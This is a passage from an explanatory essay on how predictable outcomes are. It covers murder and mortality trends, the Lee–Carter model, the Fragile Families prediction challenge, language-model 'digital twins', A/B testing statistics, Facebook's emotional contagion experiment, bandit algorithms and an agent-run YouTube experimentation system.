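Chance can't explain changes of this size. The 2025 rate corresponds to about 14,000 murders, about 3,100 fewer than the year before. If murders were independent and the underlying risk had not changed, the difference between the two years would have a standard deviation of about 180.

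The fall was also widespread. Murders declined by 27.4% in cities of 500,000 to a million people, by about 18% in larger cities and by 9.2% in rural counties. One would expect this pattern from a common shock or from several national changes at once. Police are unlikely to have produced the fall by reclassifying crimes to improve their records, since a murder is much harder to reclassify than a theft.

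Nobody has established how much each cause contributed to the rise in American killings in 2020. Most of the additional killings involved guns, and Americans had been buying guns in record numbers. The pandemic had closed schools and disrupted social services since March, but it does not explain the rise by itself, because most other rich countries had no comparable rise. Killings rose especially sharply after a police officer murdered George Floyd in Minneapolis in late May. Researchers dispute whether this was because police did less, people trusted them less, or for some other reason.

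The causes of the decline are just as uncertain. NBC Palm Springs' *US Murder Rate Falls to Lowest Level Since the 1950s* (2026) reports that President Donald Trump credited his administration, and that FBI director Kash Patel pointed to federal support for cities and local police. Their policies may have contributed in 2025 but cannot have started the decline, because the rate fell by 9% in 2023 and 15% in 2024, before Trump returned to office. Adam Gelb of the Council on Criminal Justice, a nonpartisan research group, notes that murder has fallen in cities with different political leadership, economic conditions and approaches to public safety. This is evidence against any local programme being the main cause, though a national one could still be.

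### The Lee–Carter model

Death rates have been much easier to forecast. In 1992 the demographer Ronald Lee and his colleague Lawrence Carter published a model that became a standard method:

ln m(x,t) = a(x) + b(x)·k(t) + error

Here m(x,t) is the death rate at age x in year t, and ln is the natural logarithm. The model has three parts:

- a(x) is the average of the logarithm at age x over the years in the data. It captures the fact that 80-year-olds die more often than 20-year-olds.
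- k(t) is a single number for each year, which falls as mortality improves across the population.
- b(x) measures how strongly the death rate at age x responds when k changes.

Doubling every b and halving every k would leave the predictions unchanged, so Lee and Carter required the b values to add up to 1 and the k values to add up to 0. They first chose the values that best fitted American death rates from 1933 to 1987, then adjusted each year's k so that the model gave the correct total number of deaths for that year.

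Only k has to be forecast. It had fallen at a roughly constant pace, so they treated it as a random walk with drift:

k(t) = k(t−1) − 0.365 + random change

The random change had a standard deviation of about 0.65. Over ten years, k should fall by 3.65. The death rate would then drop by about 20% in an age group with a b of 0.06, and by about 10% in one with a b of 0.03.

The expected fall grows in proportion to the number of years, but the spread of the random changes grows only with the square root of that number. After 10 years the spread is 2.1, more than half the expected fall. After 50 years it is 4.6, a quarter of the expected fall of 18. These figures assume that the drift stays the same, and that assumption is the model's main weakness.

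Lee and Timothy Miller tested the method in 2001 by using earlier data to make forecasts as if from various past years. Forecasts for 1998 that started after 1945 missed American life expectancy by less than two years. They were usually too low, though less so than those of the US Social Security Administration. Actual life expectancy fell inside the 95% intervals 97% of the time. Because b(x) is fixed, the method had trouble when the ages that benefited most changed. Early in the twentieth century medicine and sanitation mainly saved children, and later progress mainly helped older people.

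Lee and Carter's original forecast has proved too optimistic. They expected American life expectancy to rise by 10.5 years, to 86 in 2065. A steady rise would have brought it to about 79.7 in 2019, but the actual figure was 78.8, hardly higher than in 2010. Progress against heart disease had slowed and drug overdoses had increased. After three decades the forecast was only about a year too high, but the error arose because the trend it extrapolated had changed.

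### Mortality during and after the pandemic

The World Health Organization estimates that about 14.9 million more people died worldwide in 2020 and 2021 than would have died without the pandemic, an increase of roughly 13%. The next table shows American deaths per 100,000 people, from the National Center for Health Statistics, adjusted for changes in the population's age structure. The "earlier path" continues the average decline from 2010 to 2019, about 0.5% a year.

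| Year | Death rate | Earlier path | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 715 | 715 | 0% |
| 2020 | 835 | 712 | 17% |
| 2021 | 880 | 708 | 24% |
| 2022 | 799 | 705 | 13% |
| 2023 | 751 | 702 | 7% |
| 2024 | 722 | 698 | 3% |

By 2024 the death rate was 1% above its 2019 level and about 3% above the earlier path. Life expectancy fell from 78.8 years in 2019 to 76.4 in 2021, then rose to 79.0 in 2024. Part of this recovery came from deaths from drug overdoses, which fell by about a quarter in 2024. The pandemic may also have killed some frail people who would otherwise have died in the following years, which would lower the later rates. Sweden recovered sooner, with life expectancy above its 2019 level by 2023.

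The pandemic exposed a problem with the random walk, in which every shock is permanent. A forecaster who started from the 2021 rate and applied the usual decline would have predicted about 867 for 2024, which is 20% too high. Starting from the 2019 rate would have given a forecast 3% too low. Lee and Carter faced the same choice with the 1918 influenza epidemic and treated it as a temporary jump. They could easily justify that decades later, but a forecaster in 2021 had to guess how much of the rise would last.

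### Yearly changes in deaths and murders

From one year to the next, murder rates typically change about four times as much as death rates. The table uses the same American sources and ignores whether a change was up or down. Since the FBI rounds its rates to one decimal place, a single yearly change in the murder rate could be off by up to two percentage points.

| | Death rate | Murder rate |
|---|---|---|
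| Median yearly change, 2007 to 2019 | 1.0% | 4.0% |
| Largest yearly change, 2007 to 2019 | 3.3% | 11% |
| Change in 2020 | 17% | about 30% |
| Spread of a yearly change expected from chance | 0.09% | 1.1% |

Before the pandemic, a forecast that repeated the previous year's figure would therefore usually have been within about 1% for deaths and 4% for murders. Yet the typical change in the death rate was about 11 times the spread expected from chance alone, compared with less than 4 times for murders, which are much rarer.

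## How well single lives and single successes can be predicted, 2006 to 2026

In the Dutch contest on births, nearly half the people who the best model predicted would have a child did not have one. In an earlier American contest, the Fragile Families Challenge, entrants predicted school grades, evictions and job losses. The best entries were only a little better than guessing the average.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

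The Fragile Families study follows children born in large American cities around the year 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Researchers collected data at the child's birth and at ages 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) used the data to run a prediction contest, described in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, which drew valid entries from 160 teams. Each team received 12,942 variables about 4,242 families, covering the child's life up to age nine. It also received the outcomes at age 15 for half the families and had to predict them for the rest.

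Two of the six outcomes were the child's grade point average (GPA) and grit, a self-rated measure of persistence. Two others, eviction and material hardship (such as going hungry or leaving bills unpaid), concerned the household. The last two were whether the child's main caregiver had been laid off and whether that caregiver had taken part in job training.

The organisers scored predictions by R², the fraction of the squared error that a model removes compared with guessing the average for everyone. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than guessing the average. Their benchmark was a simple regression on four variables. Three described the mother at the child's birth (race or ethnicity, marital status and education), and the fourth was the same outcome, or something close to it, measured when the child was nine. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* (Domingue,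 Rahal and colleagues, 2025) gives the exact scores for the three yes-or-no outcomes.

| Outcome at age 15 | Best R² of 160 teams | R² of the four-variable benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Material hardship | about 0.2 | somewhat lower |
| GPA | 0.19 | somewhat lower |
| Grit | about 0.05 | somewhat lower |
| Job training | 0.050 | 0.049 |
| Eviction | 0.044 | 0.014 |
| Layoff | 0.028 | 0.009 |

Someone who guessed the average GPA for every child would typically miss by about 0.65 of a grade point, and the best model missed by about 0.59. About 6% of families reported an eviction, and the best model for predicting it had an R² of 0.044. If that model's probabilities were well calibrated, this R² implies an average predicted risk of about 10% for the families who reported an eviction and about 6% for the others.

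The top scores are slightly too high because the organisers used the same families to pick the best of 160 entries and to score it. The task was also easier than real forecasting because the teams could learn from other families' outcomes when the child was 15.

The teams used very different methods, but for every outcome the two most dissimilar entries were closer to each other than the best entry was to the truth. The entries also tended to fail on the same families, such as those with unusually high or low grades. A cleverer method is therefore unlikely to do much better with the same data. Salganik told Maffeo and Rudin in an interview that he had expected machine learning to do much better with so much information. He also found it basically impossible to understand how the winning model for GPA, grit and layoffs worked. *Winning Models for Grade Point Average, Grit, and Layoff* (Rigobon,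 Jahani and colleagues, 2019) reports that this model beat always predicting the average by at most 20%.

### Luck, missing facts and too few families

Sara McLanahan, who helped to lead the underlying study, thought the explanation was either that luck plays a major role in people's lives or that social scientists' theories leave out important variables (Princeton SPIA, 2020).

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, divide the error more precisely:

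expected squared error = irreducible error + learning error

Irreducible error is the variation in outcomes among people who look identical in the data. No method can remove it without more information about them. Learning error is the gap between a model's prediction for such people and their true average, which the model has to estimate from a limited sample.

To find out where the irreducible error came from, the researchers interviewed 40 of the families, mostly choosing those whose children's grades were far from the best model's prediction. The father of a girl they call Bella died after she turned nine, her mother became depressed, and Bella eventually dropped out of school. Charles had a predicted GPA of 3.15 but reported 1.75, because that term he attended his online school from the basement, where he played video games. His mother ended this and his grades recovered. Lola's GPA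 was 3.75, higher than the predicted 3.04. An elderly neighbour had got her ready for school each morning while her mother was involved in illegal activities, and the survey did not record such help.

Stories like these are easy to find once the outcome is known, and Xu and colleagues warn that somebody can always construct a theory to fit a past event. Lundberg and colleagues reduced this risk by having each interview led by someone who did not know the child's real or predicted grades. But they did not test whether a model that included such facts would have predicted better, and no single missing variable recurred often enough to seem like the explanation. Charles's case also suggests that the outcome measure was part of the problem. The survey recorded grades for only one term, so the teams had to predict temporary ups and downs as well as lasting differences between children.

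Data on more families would reduce learning error but leave irreducible error unchanged. More variables per family would reduce irreducible error but make learning harder. With 1,000 variables, even a linear model with a term for each variable and each pair of variables has 500,500 coefficients, and the teams had outcomes for at most 2,121 families. The Dutch contest, which predicted births, provided data on millions of people, so a shortage of cases can't fully explain its errors. The same may not be true of predicting grades.

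### Why some tasks give higher scores

Other research seems to show that people are highly predictable. In 2010 the physicist Chaoming Song and his colleagues studied three months of location records from 50,000 mobile-phone users. They estimated that an ideal algorithm could guess a typical user's whereabouts correctly up to 93% of the time.

This figure is an upper limit, which they calculated from how repetitive the movements were. They first measured each person's entropy S, the uncertainty about the next location given all the earlier ones. (One bit of entropy is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.) The highest possible share of correct guesses, Π, then solves

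S = −Π·log₂Π − (1−Π)·log₂(1−Π) + (1−Π)·log₂(N−1)

where N is the number of places the person visits. The first two terms are the uncertainty about whether the guess is right, and the last is the uncertainty about where the person is if it is wrong. A typical S was about 0.8 bits. For someone with 75 regular places, this gives a Π of 0.93.

Xu and colleagues explain that such a limit helps in judging how much existing algorithms could improve. It does not mean that an algorithm has reached 93%, and much of that score would come from predicting routine. If somebody changes location four times a day, a forecaster who always guesses that they are where they were an hour ago will be right for 20 hours out of 24, or 83% of the time, but will miss every move. Lundberg and colleagues expect better predictions when the forecast covers a short period or when the same outcome in the past is a good guide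 to the future. Forecasts of hourly location meet both conditions, whereas forecasts of a child's grades six years ahead fail the first and meet the second only weakly, if at all.

Germans Savcisens and his colleagues attempted something closer to the Fragile Families task with life2vec, a Danish model published in December 2023. They put each person's register entries, such as jobs, income and diagnoses, in chronological order and trained the model to process them much as a language model processes words. One of its tasks was to predict which people aged 35 to 65 would die within four years. Press coverage put its accuracy at about 78% on a test group in which half the people had died.

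The balance of that group makes the model's 78% accuracy look more useful for picking out individuals than it is. Suppose that 2% of a population of 10,000 die in the period, and that the model is right about 78% of those who die and 78% of those who survive. It will correctly flag 156 of the 200 deaths, but it will also flag 2,156 survivors, so only about one flag in 15 will be right.

R² also becomes hard to compare when one event is much rarer than another. In the Fragile Families Challenge the best team's gain over the benchmark was 0.030 for evictions and 0.019 for layoffs, which suggests more progress on evictions. Domingue and colleagues instead imagine a bet between someone who knows only the weaker predictions and someone who knows the better ones. They convert each set of predictions into a biased coin that is equally uncertain, and call the coins' probabilities of heads w₀ and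 w₁. With odds that would be fair for the weaker coin, the better-informed person expects to win

(w₁ − w₀) / w₀

for every dollar staked. On this measure the gain was 1 cent for layoffs and half a cent for evictions, which reverses the order. Only 6% of families reported an eviction, so there was less uncertainty to remove in the first place.

They apply the same measure to many other outcomes. The next table shows expected winnings against someone who knows only the base rate.

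| Outcome | Information used | Winnings per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Eviction | Best Fragile Families model | 0.7 cents |
| Layoff | Best Fragile Families model | 1.4 cents |
| American party affiliation, 1976 | Age, sex and race | 2.6 cents |
| Job training | Best Fragile Families model | 2.8 cents |
| American party affiliation, 1991 | Age, sex and race | 25.6 cents |
| Diabetes | Clinical data | 61.7 cents |

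In 1991, three basic facts about an American predicted party affiliation far better than the teams' thousands of variables predicted a future layoff. In 1976 the same three facts had only a tenth as much predictive power, so predictability depends on the period as well as on the outcome. Party affiliation and diabetes are also conditions that people already have when researchers collect the data, and inferring them is a different task from predicting what will happen to someone years later. *Mind the Gaps* cites another result of this kind, in which Facebook "likes" distinguished Democrats from Republicans in 85% of cases.

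### Hit songs in the Music Lab

Successes in a market can be hard to predict because buyers influence one another. In 2006 Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published an experiment on this, now known as Music Lab. *Predictability and Prediction for an Experimental Cultural Market* (Colbaugh, Glass and Ormerod, 2009) describes its design. More than 14,000 people visited a website where they could listen to and download 48 songs by unknown bands. The site randomly assigned some visitors to see only the names of the songs and bands, and the rest to one of eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song.

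The worlds had the same songs and similar audiences, so large differences between their final charts had to come from chance and from visitors copying one another. Visible counts made the hits bigger and harder to predict, and both effects grew when the influence was stronger. A song's popularity among people who saw no counts was only weakly related to its success in the worlds. Watts later gave the example of "Lockdown" by 52metro, which came 26th among people who saw no counts, first in one world and 40th in another. The best songs still rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well.

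A small model from Colbaugh and colleagues helps to explain this. Each visitor chooses between songs A and B, and picks A with probability

β·π + (1−β)·f

Here π is the probability of choosing A without influence, f is A's current share of downloads, and β is the weight that visitors give to their own taste. Visitors ignore the download counts if β is 1 and mostly follow them if β is close to 0.

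Suppose the songs are equally appealing, but A happens to get seven of the first ten downloads. Its share is then 20 percentage points above π. On average this gap shrinks in proportion to t^(−β), where t is the number of downloads so far. With β at 1, only 1% of the gap remains after 1,000 downloads, and the songs are almost level. With β at 0.1, about 63% of the gap remains, and A still leads by roughly 63 to 37.

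Every visitor in the model downloads one song, so 1,000 visitors produce 1,000 downloads whichever song wins. Total listening in a real market is less fixed, but it depends mainly on how many people listen and how often, and it can stay steady while one song replaces another at the top. A larger audience does not make the winner much easier to predict, because visitors to the same world all respond to the same chance early downloads. Music Lab therefore had only eight observations of which song wins, one per world, even though thousands of people took part.

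Influence also makes the winner easier to identify once the market has opened, because early leads tend to last. Colbaugh and colleagues used the experimenters' data to examine ten markets with strong influence. They waited until the average number of downloads per song was 10% above the median, a sign that a few songs were pulling ahead, and then predicted that the leading song would win. The prediction was right in nine of the ten markets, after only about 5% of the activity. Among the five most successful songs in each market, appeal without influence explained less than half the variation in final market share, while market share 15% of the way through explained about 80%. The results are encouraging, but the researchers designed their rule after seeing the data and tested it on only ten markets.

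### Language models that imitate particular people

Since 2024 researchers have tried to predict individuals by having a language model answer questions as they would. *Mind the Gaps*, from the simulation company Semilattice, reviews several of these studies. In the best-known one, from 2024, Joon Sung Park and his colleagues built a simulation of each of 1,052 people from a two-hour interview and a set of surveys. The simulations matched about 69% of the participants' answers to a standard social survey. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they matched about 81% of their own earlier answers. The commonly quoted result, 85% of human consistency, is the first figure divided by the second.

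This division makes sense, because nobody should expect a model to reproduce answers that people change within two weeks. However, a model's predictions could correlate more strongly with people's answers than their two sets of answers correlate with each other. If each person's two answers differ only by random noise around a stable opinion, and the two sets correlate at 0.64 across people, a model that predicted every stable opinion exactly would correlate at 0.8 with either set.

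The Twin-2K-500 project of 2025 built "digital twins" from people's answers to about 500 questions. The twins scored 0.717 for individual accuracy, or 87.7% of the score that people achieved when predicting themselves by retest, which must therefore have been about 0.82. The measure is

accuracy = 1 − (average distance between predicted and real answers ÷ length of the scale)

An accuracy score based on average error gives credit for near misses, so a model can score well without distinguishing between individuals. Suppose that on a five-point question 10% of people choose each end, 20% choose each option next to the ends, and 40% choose the middle. Predicting the middle for everyone misses by 0.8 of a point on average. That is 20% of the scale's four-point range, so the accuracy is 0.80.

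This problem shows up in the correlation, which measures whether the people with higher predicted answers gave higher ones. In a large follow-up with the same participants, the twins' answers to new material correlated with the real answers at only about 0.20 on average. Squaring this gives 0.04, so even after the best linear correction the predictions would account for about 4% of the differences between people. That is close to the best scores for grit and eviction in the Fragile Families Challenge. Human inconsistency explains little of the shortfall, because a perfect model of people's stable opinions could reach a correlation of 0.71 even if their own repeated answers correlated at only 0.5.

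The twins' answers also varied less than real people's and tended towards the population average. *Mind the Gaps* reports that many relationships between variables had the wrong strength, and some the wrong sign, when researchers estimated them from simulated people. A market researcher who used twins to find out which customers disliked a product could therefore be misled even if the average rating were correct.

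*Mind the Gaps* reports a higher accuracy of 0.775 for Semilattice's system, which simulates small merchants who take card payments. This is weak evidence of progress at predicting individuals. The system trains one model for each cluster of similar people, Semilattice dropped clusters whose models failed to train, and a language model generated the test questions from people's own writing. Semilattice also scored its own system, using different questions from those behind the 0.717 for the twins.

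The paper's simulated answers were too positive by 0.44 of a scale position on average, and the errors within a typical cluster had a spread of about 1.85 positions. If the errors were independent apart from this shared bias, averaging over 1,000 simulated people would reduce the random part to about 0.06, but the bias would still be 0.44. Such a bias would distort an estimate of the population's average opinion, but it would do less harm to a language model's forecast of an experiment's average effect, because an equal bias in both groups cancels out.

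## How online experiments measure a population's response, 2000 to 2026

Online experiments also compare two groups, so that whatever affects both equally cancels out. To find out whether a new page sells more, a company shows it to a random half of its visitors and the old page to the rest, then compares the purchase rates. This is called an A/B test. Google ran an early one in 2000 to choose how many search results to put on a page.

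Online testers took random assignment and the significance test from the British statistician Ronald Fisher, who used them in crop trials in the 1920s. They also copied mail-order advertisers, who sent different letters to different parts of a mailing list and counted the orders.

### From assignment to decision

The company first chooses a randomisation unit, the thing it will assign to one version or the other. *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of a 2020 textbook by Ron Kohavi, Diane Tang and Ya Xu, recommends assigning users rather than page views, so that each person sees the same version on every visit. Software typically turns each user's identifier into an apparently random number between 0 and 99 and shows the new version to users whose number is below 50. Two large groups formed this way will closely resemble each other in age, income and every other trait, including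 those nobody has recorded.

The company also needs a metric, the outcome it will compare. Revenue alone is a poor choice, because a site can raise it for a while by covering its pages with advertisements. Bing, Microsoft's search engine, weighs revenue against measures of user experience, such as how often people come back.

At the end of the test, the analyst subtracts the old version's average from the new version's. Chance makes this difference miss the true effect by a typical amount, the standard error:

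standard error = σ·√(2/n)

Here n is the number of users who see each version, and σ² is the variance of the metric across users. For a yes-or-no outcome such as a purchase, σ² is p(1−p), as in the earlier formulas. By convention, a difference of more than 1.96 standard errors in either direction counts as statistically significant. If the two versions worked equally well, 5% of tests would still produce a difference that large.

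The last ingredient is a stopping rule. Experimenters usually want an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of size δ, and this chance is the test's power. It requires δ to be 2.8 standard errors, which is the threshold of 1.96 plus a margin of 0.84 for bad luck. Solving for n gives 15.7·σ²/δ², which Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, round up to

n = 16·σ²/δ²

The test stops when each version has had n users. The company adopts the new version if the metric has risen significantly and nothing else important has got worse.

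### A change that says almost nothing about anyone

Suppose 5% of a shop's visitors buy something, and a new button raises this to 5.1%. To detect the change, the shop needs 16 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.001², or 760,000 users for each version. It can then expect 38,000 purchases with the old button and 38,760 with the new one. The difference of 760 has a standard deviation of about 270.

Knowing which button a visitor saw does not help predict whether that visitor will buy, because the best guess is "no purchase" either way. With half the users on each version, the button accounts for about five millionths of the variance in purchases (δ²/4, or 0.00000025, out of about 0.048). The best eviction model in the Fragile Families Challenge had an R² more than 8,000 times as high and still predicted outcomes for individual families poorly. Yet if the shop shows the new button to 100 million users, it can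 expect 100,000 more purchases.

The shop can therefore measure how its customers as a whole respond without modelling any individual customer. It only needs to know which version each user saw and whether they bought something. The same reasoning applies to a trial of a voting reminder or a health letter.

The estimate is still rather rough. With 760,000 users per version, the 95% interval would typically run from 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points, or about 30,000 to 170,000 purchases among 100 million users. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many users. *Variance Weighted Estimators to Improve Sensitivity in Online Experiments*, a Facebook research paper, notes that a larger test also exposes more people to a change that may prove harmful, and that the alternative is to reduce the variance.

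The test works without a model of individuals, but data about their past behaviour can reduce the number of users it needs. If the analyst first subtracts what each user's past behaviour predicts, the variance falls to 1−ρ² of its original value, where ρ is the correlation between past and present behaviour. With a ρ of 0.5, the shop would need 570,000 users per version instead of 760,000.

### What companies have published

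Kohavi and his co-authors report that the larger companies start more than 100 new treatments every working day. Bing alone runs over 10,000 tests a year, according to *Introduction and Motivation*. Most of the ideas fail to improve the metric they target, especially in products that engineers have already refined for years.

A low success rate also makes significant results less trustworthy. Suppose a company tests 1,000 ideas, of which 100 really help. With 80% power it will detect 80 of them. Of the 900 useless ideas, 2.5% will look like significant improvements by chance, which adds 22 or 23 false successes. In general, if h is the share of ideas that help, the share of apparent successes that are false is

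0.025·(1−h) / [0.025·(1−h) + power·h]

Kohavi and colleagues applied this formula to published success rates. They caution that companies count successes differently, so the rates are only rough.

| Source | Ideas that help | False successes at 80% power | False successes at 20% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 33% | 5.9% | 20.0% |
| Bing | 15% | 15.0% | 41.5% |
| Booking.com, Google Ads, Netflix | 10% | 22.0% | 52.9% |
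| Airbnb search | 8% | 26.4% | 59.0% |

The best-known success is a change to Bing's advertisements. In 2012 an employee suggested lengthening their headlines by adding the first line of the text below. Managers gave the idea low priority, and more than six months passed before a developer tried it because it was easy to code. Within hours an automatic alert warned that revenue was suspiciously high. Such alerts usually point to a bug, but Bing repeated the test several times and confirmed that the gain was real. Revenue rose by 12%, worth over $100 million a year in the United States alone. Bing finds simple changes with such a large effect only once every few years.

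Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018), in *A/B Testing with Fat Tails*, used Bing's test records to measure how much the gains from different ideas vary. They found that the top 2% of ideas accounted for roughly three quarters of the total gain.

A company does best to run a few large tests if most of its progress comes from small improvements, but to try many ideas on fewer users each if it comes from rare, big successes. In the shop example, detecting a rise from 5% to 5.5% takes only 30,400 users per version, so the traffic for one test of the button would be enough for 25 such tests.

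Each small test would have less than a one-in-ten chance of detecting a gain of 0.1 points, so running such tests seems to conflict with Kohavi and his co-authors' advice against low-power tests. The company can follow both recommendations if it uses small tests to look only for large effects and repeats any surprising result before acting on it.

### Facebook's test of emotional contagion

In January 2012 Facebook ran a one-week experiment on the mood of its users' posts. It hid some posts containing positive words from one group's news feeds, and some containing negative words from another's. Including control groups, the study covered 689,003 people. Adam Kramer of Facebook published it in 2014 with Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock.

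When Facebook showed users fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand, and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. When it showed them fewer negative posts, the share of negative words fell by 0.07 points and that of positive words rose by 0.06. The largest of these effects was about 0.02 standard deviations, which explains about one ten-thousandth of the variation between users. Kramer and his co-authors argued that effects smaller than this would still change hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day on a network of Facebook's size.

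The result is good evidence that the feed changed what people wrote, but weaker evidence that it changed how they felt. The researchers counted words, and people may adopt the tone of what they have just read without feeling any different.

Most of the public dispute was about consent. The paper claimed that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's data policy. The review board at Cornell University, where Guillory and Hancock had worked on the study, decided that its rules on human research did not apply because Facebook had run the experiment itself. In a later expression of concern, the journal acknowledged that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the federal rules on research, but said that the data collection might not have been fully consistent with obtaining informed consent and letting users opt out.

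Defenders replied that Facebook constantly changes everyone's feed without asking, and that trying a change on some users first is safer. This is a good argument for testing changes the company would otherwise introduce untested. It applies less well here, because the experiment was meant to find out whether emotions spread, and users gained nothing from having their friends' cheerful posts hidden.

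Ferrara and Yang (2015), in *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media*, objected that experiments that manipulate social media content on a massive scale have unknown consequences for the people involved. They studied Twitter users without changing what anyone saw. This avoided the ethical problem, but without random assignment they needed a statistical model to separate contagion from other reasons why people's moods might match.

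### Stopping early and picking winners

The 5% error rate holds only if the analyst looks at the result once, at the planned end. Many analysts look every day and stop as soon as the difference is significant. If the two versions are really equal, an analyst who looks five times at even intervals has a 14% chance of finding a significant difference at least once, and one who looks ten times has a 19% chance. The simplest remedy is to fix the duration in advance and keep to it. Another is a sequential test, which allows repeated looks but requires stronger evidence at each one. For ten looks, a threshold of about 2.56 standard errors each time keeps the overall error rate at 5%.

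Selecting the version that performs best in a test causes a different error. Its measured gain tends to be too large, because the result often reflects good luck as well as a real improvement. The problem is worst in small tests, where only a greatly exaggerated result can reach statistical significance.

Kohavi and colleagues describe a website that reported a 337% increase in conversions (visits that led to the desired action, such as a purchase). The old page had 3 conversions from 82 visitors, and the new one had 12 from 75. The p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the pages were equally good, was 0.009. But the test would have needed about 41,600 visitors per page to detect a 10% improvement, and with about 80 its power was only 3%. If a third of such ideas help, the formula above gives a 63% chance that the reported improvement is a false positive.

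Eighty visitors per page are enough to detect a true gain of 337%, so the argument depends on how plausible such a gain is. The three researchers had been involved in tens of thousands of tests and had never seen a change improve conversions by anything close to that.

A second test with new users removes the bias, because the luck of the first test does not carry over. In a comment on the paper, Kohavi explains that Airbnb's search team required a p-value below 0.01 and repeated any test with a p-value between 0.01 and 0.10.

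Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests*, describe a remedy that uses a company's past tests to correct each new estimate. In the simplest version, the true effects of ideas vary around zero with standard deviation τ, and the analyst multiplies the measured gain by

τ² / (τ² + standard error²)

Suppose τ is 0.05 percentage points for the shop. Its test of the button has a standard error of 0.035 points, so the multiplier is two thirds, and a measured gain of 0.1 points becomes 0.067. If the shop's effects had fat tails like Bing's, this rule would shrink the rare big successes too much, so the analyst should shrink them less than ordinary ones.

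### Effects that fade or spread

Regular visitors may click on a new button because it is new. If this novelty effect raises the purchase rate by 0.3 percentage points in the first week and by nothing afterwards, a two-week test will show an average gain of about 0.15 points that will not last. A test can also understate the benefit of a better layout if people need time to learn it. Analysts can check for both problems by plotting the effect against the number of days since each user first saw the change, and running the test until the curve levels off. They can also look separately at new customers, who have never used the old version.

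Interference, where one user's version affects another user's behaviour, is harder to deal with. The basic comparison assumes there is none, which is often false on a social network. *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks* (Coviello, Sohn and colleagues, 2014) found that rain changed the emotional content of Facebook users' posts and of posts by their friends in cities where it was not raining. If a new feature makes people post more, and their friends in the control group post more in response, the difference between the groups will understate the effect of giving the feature to everyone.

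In a market, interference can have the opposite result. Suppose a travel site has 1,000 rooms for a busy weekend and will fill them all with or without a new booking page. In a test, half the visitors see the new page, which helps them book faster. They take 550 rooms, leaving 450 for the other half, so the new page appears to increase bookings by 22%. Giving it to every visitor would not increase total bookings, because the site has only 1,000 rooms to fill.

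The usual remedy is to assign whole groups of people who influence one another, such as towns, to the same version. Music Lab did something similar by giving each world its own download counts. This costs precision, because people in the same town also share local shocks. The variance of the comparison grows by a factor of

1 + (m−1)·r

where m is the number of users per town and r is the correlation between the outcomes of two users in the same town. The shop's test needed 1.52 million users in all, which could be 1,000 towns of 1,520 users. Even if r is only 0.001, the factor is about 2.5, so the shop would need about 2,500 towns.

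### When the short-term metric points the wrong way

In 2012, Bing's experimenters described a bug that had given one group of users poor search results. Queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%, because people had to search again and clicked on more advertisements. The bug was a success by either metric, but over years it would have driven people to other search engines.

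A company can reduce this risk by choosing a short-term metric that predicts long-term results well. For Bing, visits per user is a better metric than the number of queries, because satisfied users return more often. A company can also keep a small random group on the old version for months after everyone else has switched. In 2015 Google researchers reported that people in long experiments learned to ignore advertisements when they were shown more of them or poorer ones. Because of this finding, Google had halved the number of advertisements in mobile searches. It expected to lose revenue at first and recover it as users learned to pay more attention.

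No long experiment can rule out a slower effect, though, and few companies will wait a year before deciding on a button.

### Bandit algorithms

An ordinary A/B test sends half its users to the worse version until it ends, whereas a bandit algorithm shifts users towards the better version as data arrive. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine. A gambler facing several machines must divide his coins between learning which pays best and playing the one that seems best so far.

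William Thompson proposed one such method in 1933, with medical treatments in mind. For each new visitor, the algorithm randomly draws a plausible purchase rate for each version, giving more weight to rates that fit the data well. It then shows the version with the highest draw. Suppose version A has had 50 purchases from 1,000 visitors and version B has had 65. B's draw will be higher about 92% of the time, so about 92% of the next visitors will see B. The rest will see A, in case its poor start was bad luck.

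Bandits are most useful when there are many versions, when the differences are large, or when the choice soon expires, as with a news headline. They help much less in the shop example, where an equal split loses only 760 purchases, compared with the 100,000 the shop stands to gain afterwards. The algorithm would also learn slowly, because after 10,000 users per version the better button would be ahead only about 63% of the time.

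Changing the split during an experiment can also make one version look better when both are equally good. Suppose 10,000 people visit each day, and 5% of them buy on Friday and 8% on Saturday, whichever version they see. The algorithm splits visitors equally on Friday but, after a lucky start for B, sends 90% of them to B on Saturday. Over both days, A has a purchase rate of 5.5% and B has one of 6.9%, only because a larger share of B's visitors came on Saturday. To avoid this mistake, the analyst has to compare the versions within each day.

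A contextual bandit also uses information about the visit, such as device type or time of day, to learn which version works best for each kind of visitor. The choice is more personal, but the algorithm still learns from average responses among similar people, so it can choose well even if it predicts very few purchases correctly.

### Tests that AI systems design and run

A standard bandit chooses among options that people have written. Since 2025, companies have begun using language models to write the options and, in some cases, to run the tests. Nearly all the evidence on how well this works comes from those companies.

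*Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a YouTube system with two agents, which are language models that can use software tools. One agent proposes changes to the model that ranks videos, trains the altered versions and scores them on past data. The other picks the most promising versions, assigns live users to them and ends unpromising tests. People supply the initial research idea and review the final metrics. The system runs on the order of 100 experiments a week, while engineers working by hand run one to ten.

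The improvements it found were small. The largest, measured across all of YouTube, was 0.08%, with a 95% interval from 0.04% to 0.13%. Three of the nine changes reported had no clear effect across the site, though two of those three improved the page they applied to. The gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the paper reports successful candidates from a much larger number of attempts. On average, they were still larger than 64% of the changes human engineers had launched in the previous six months.

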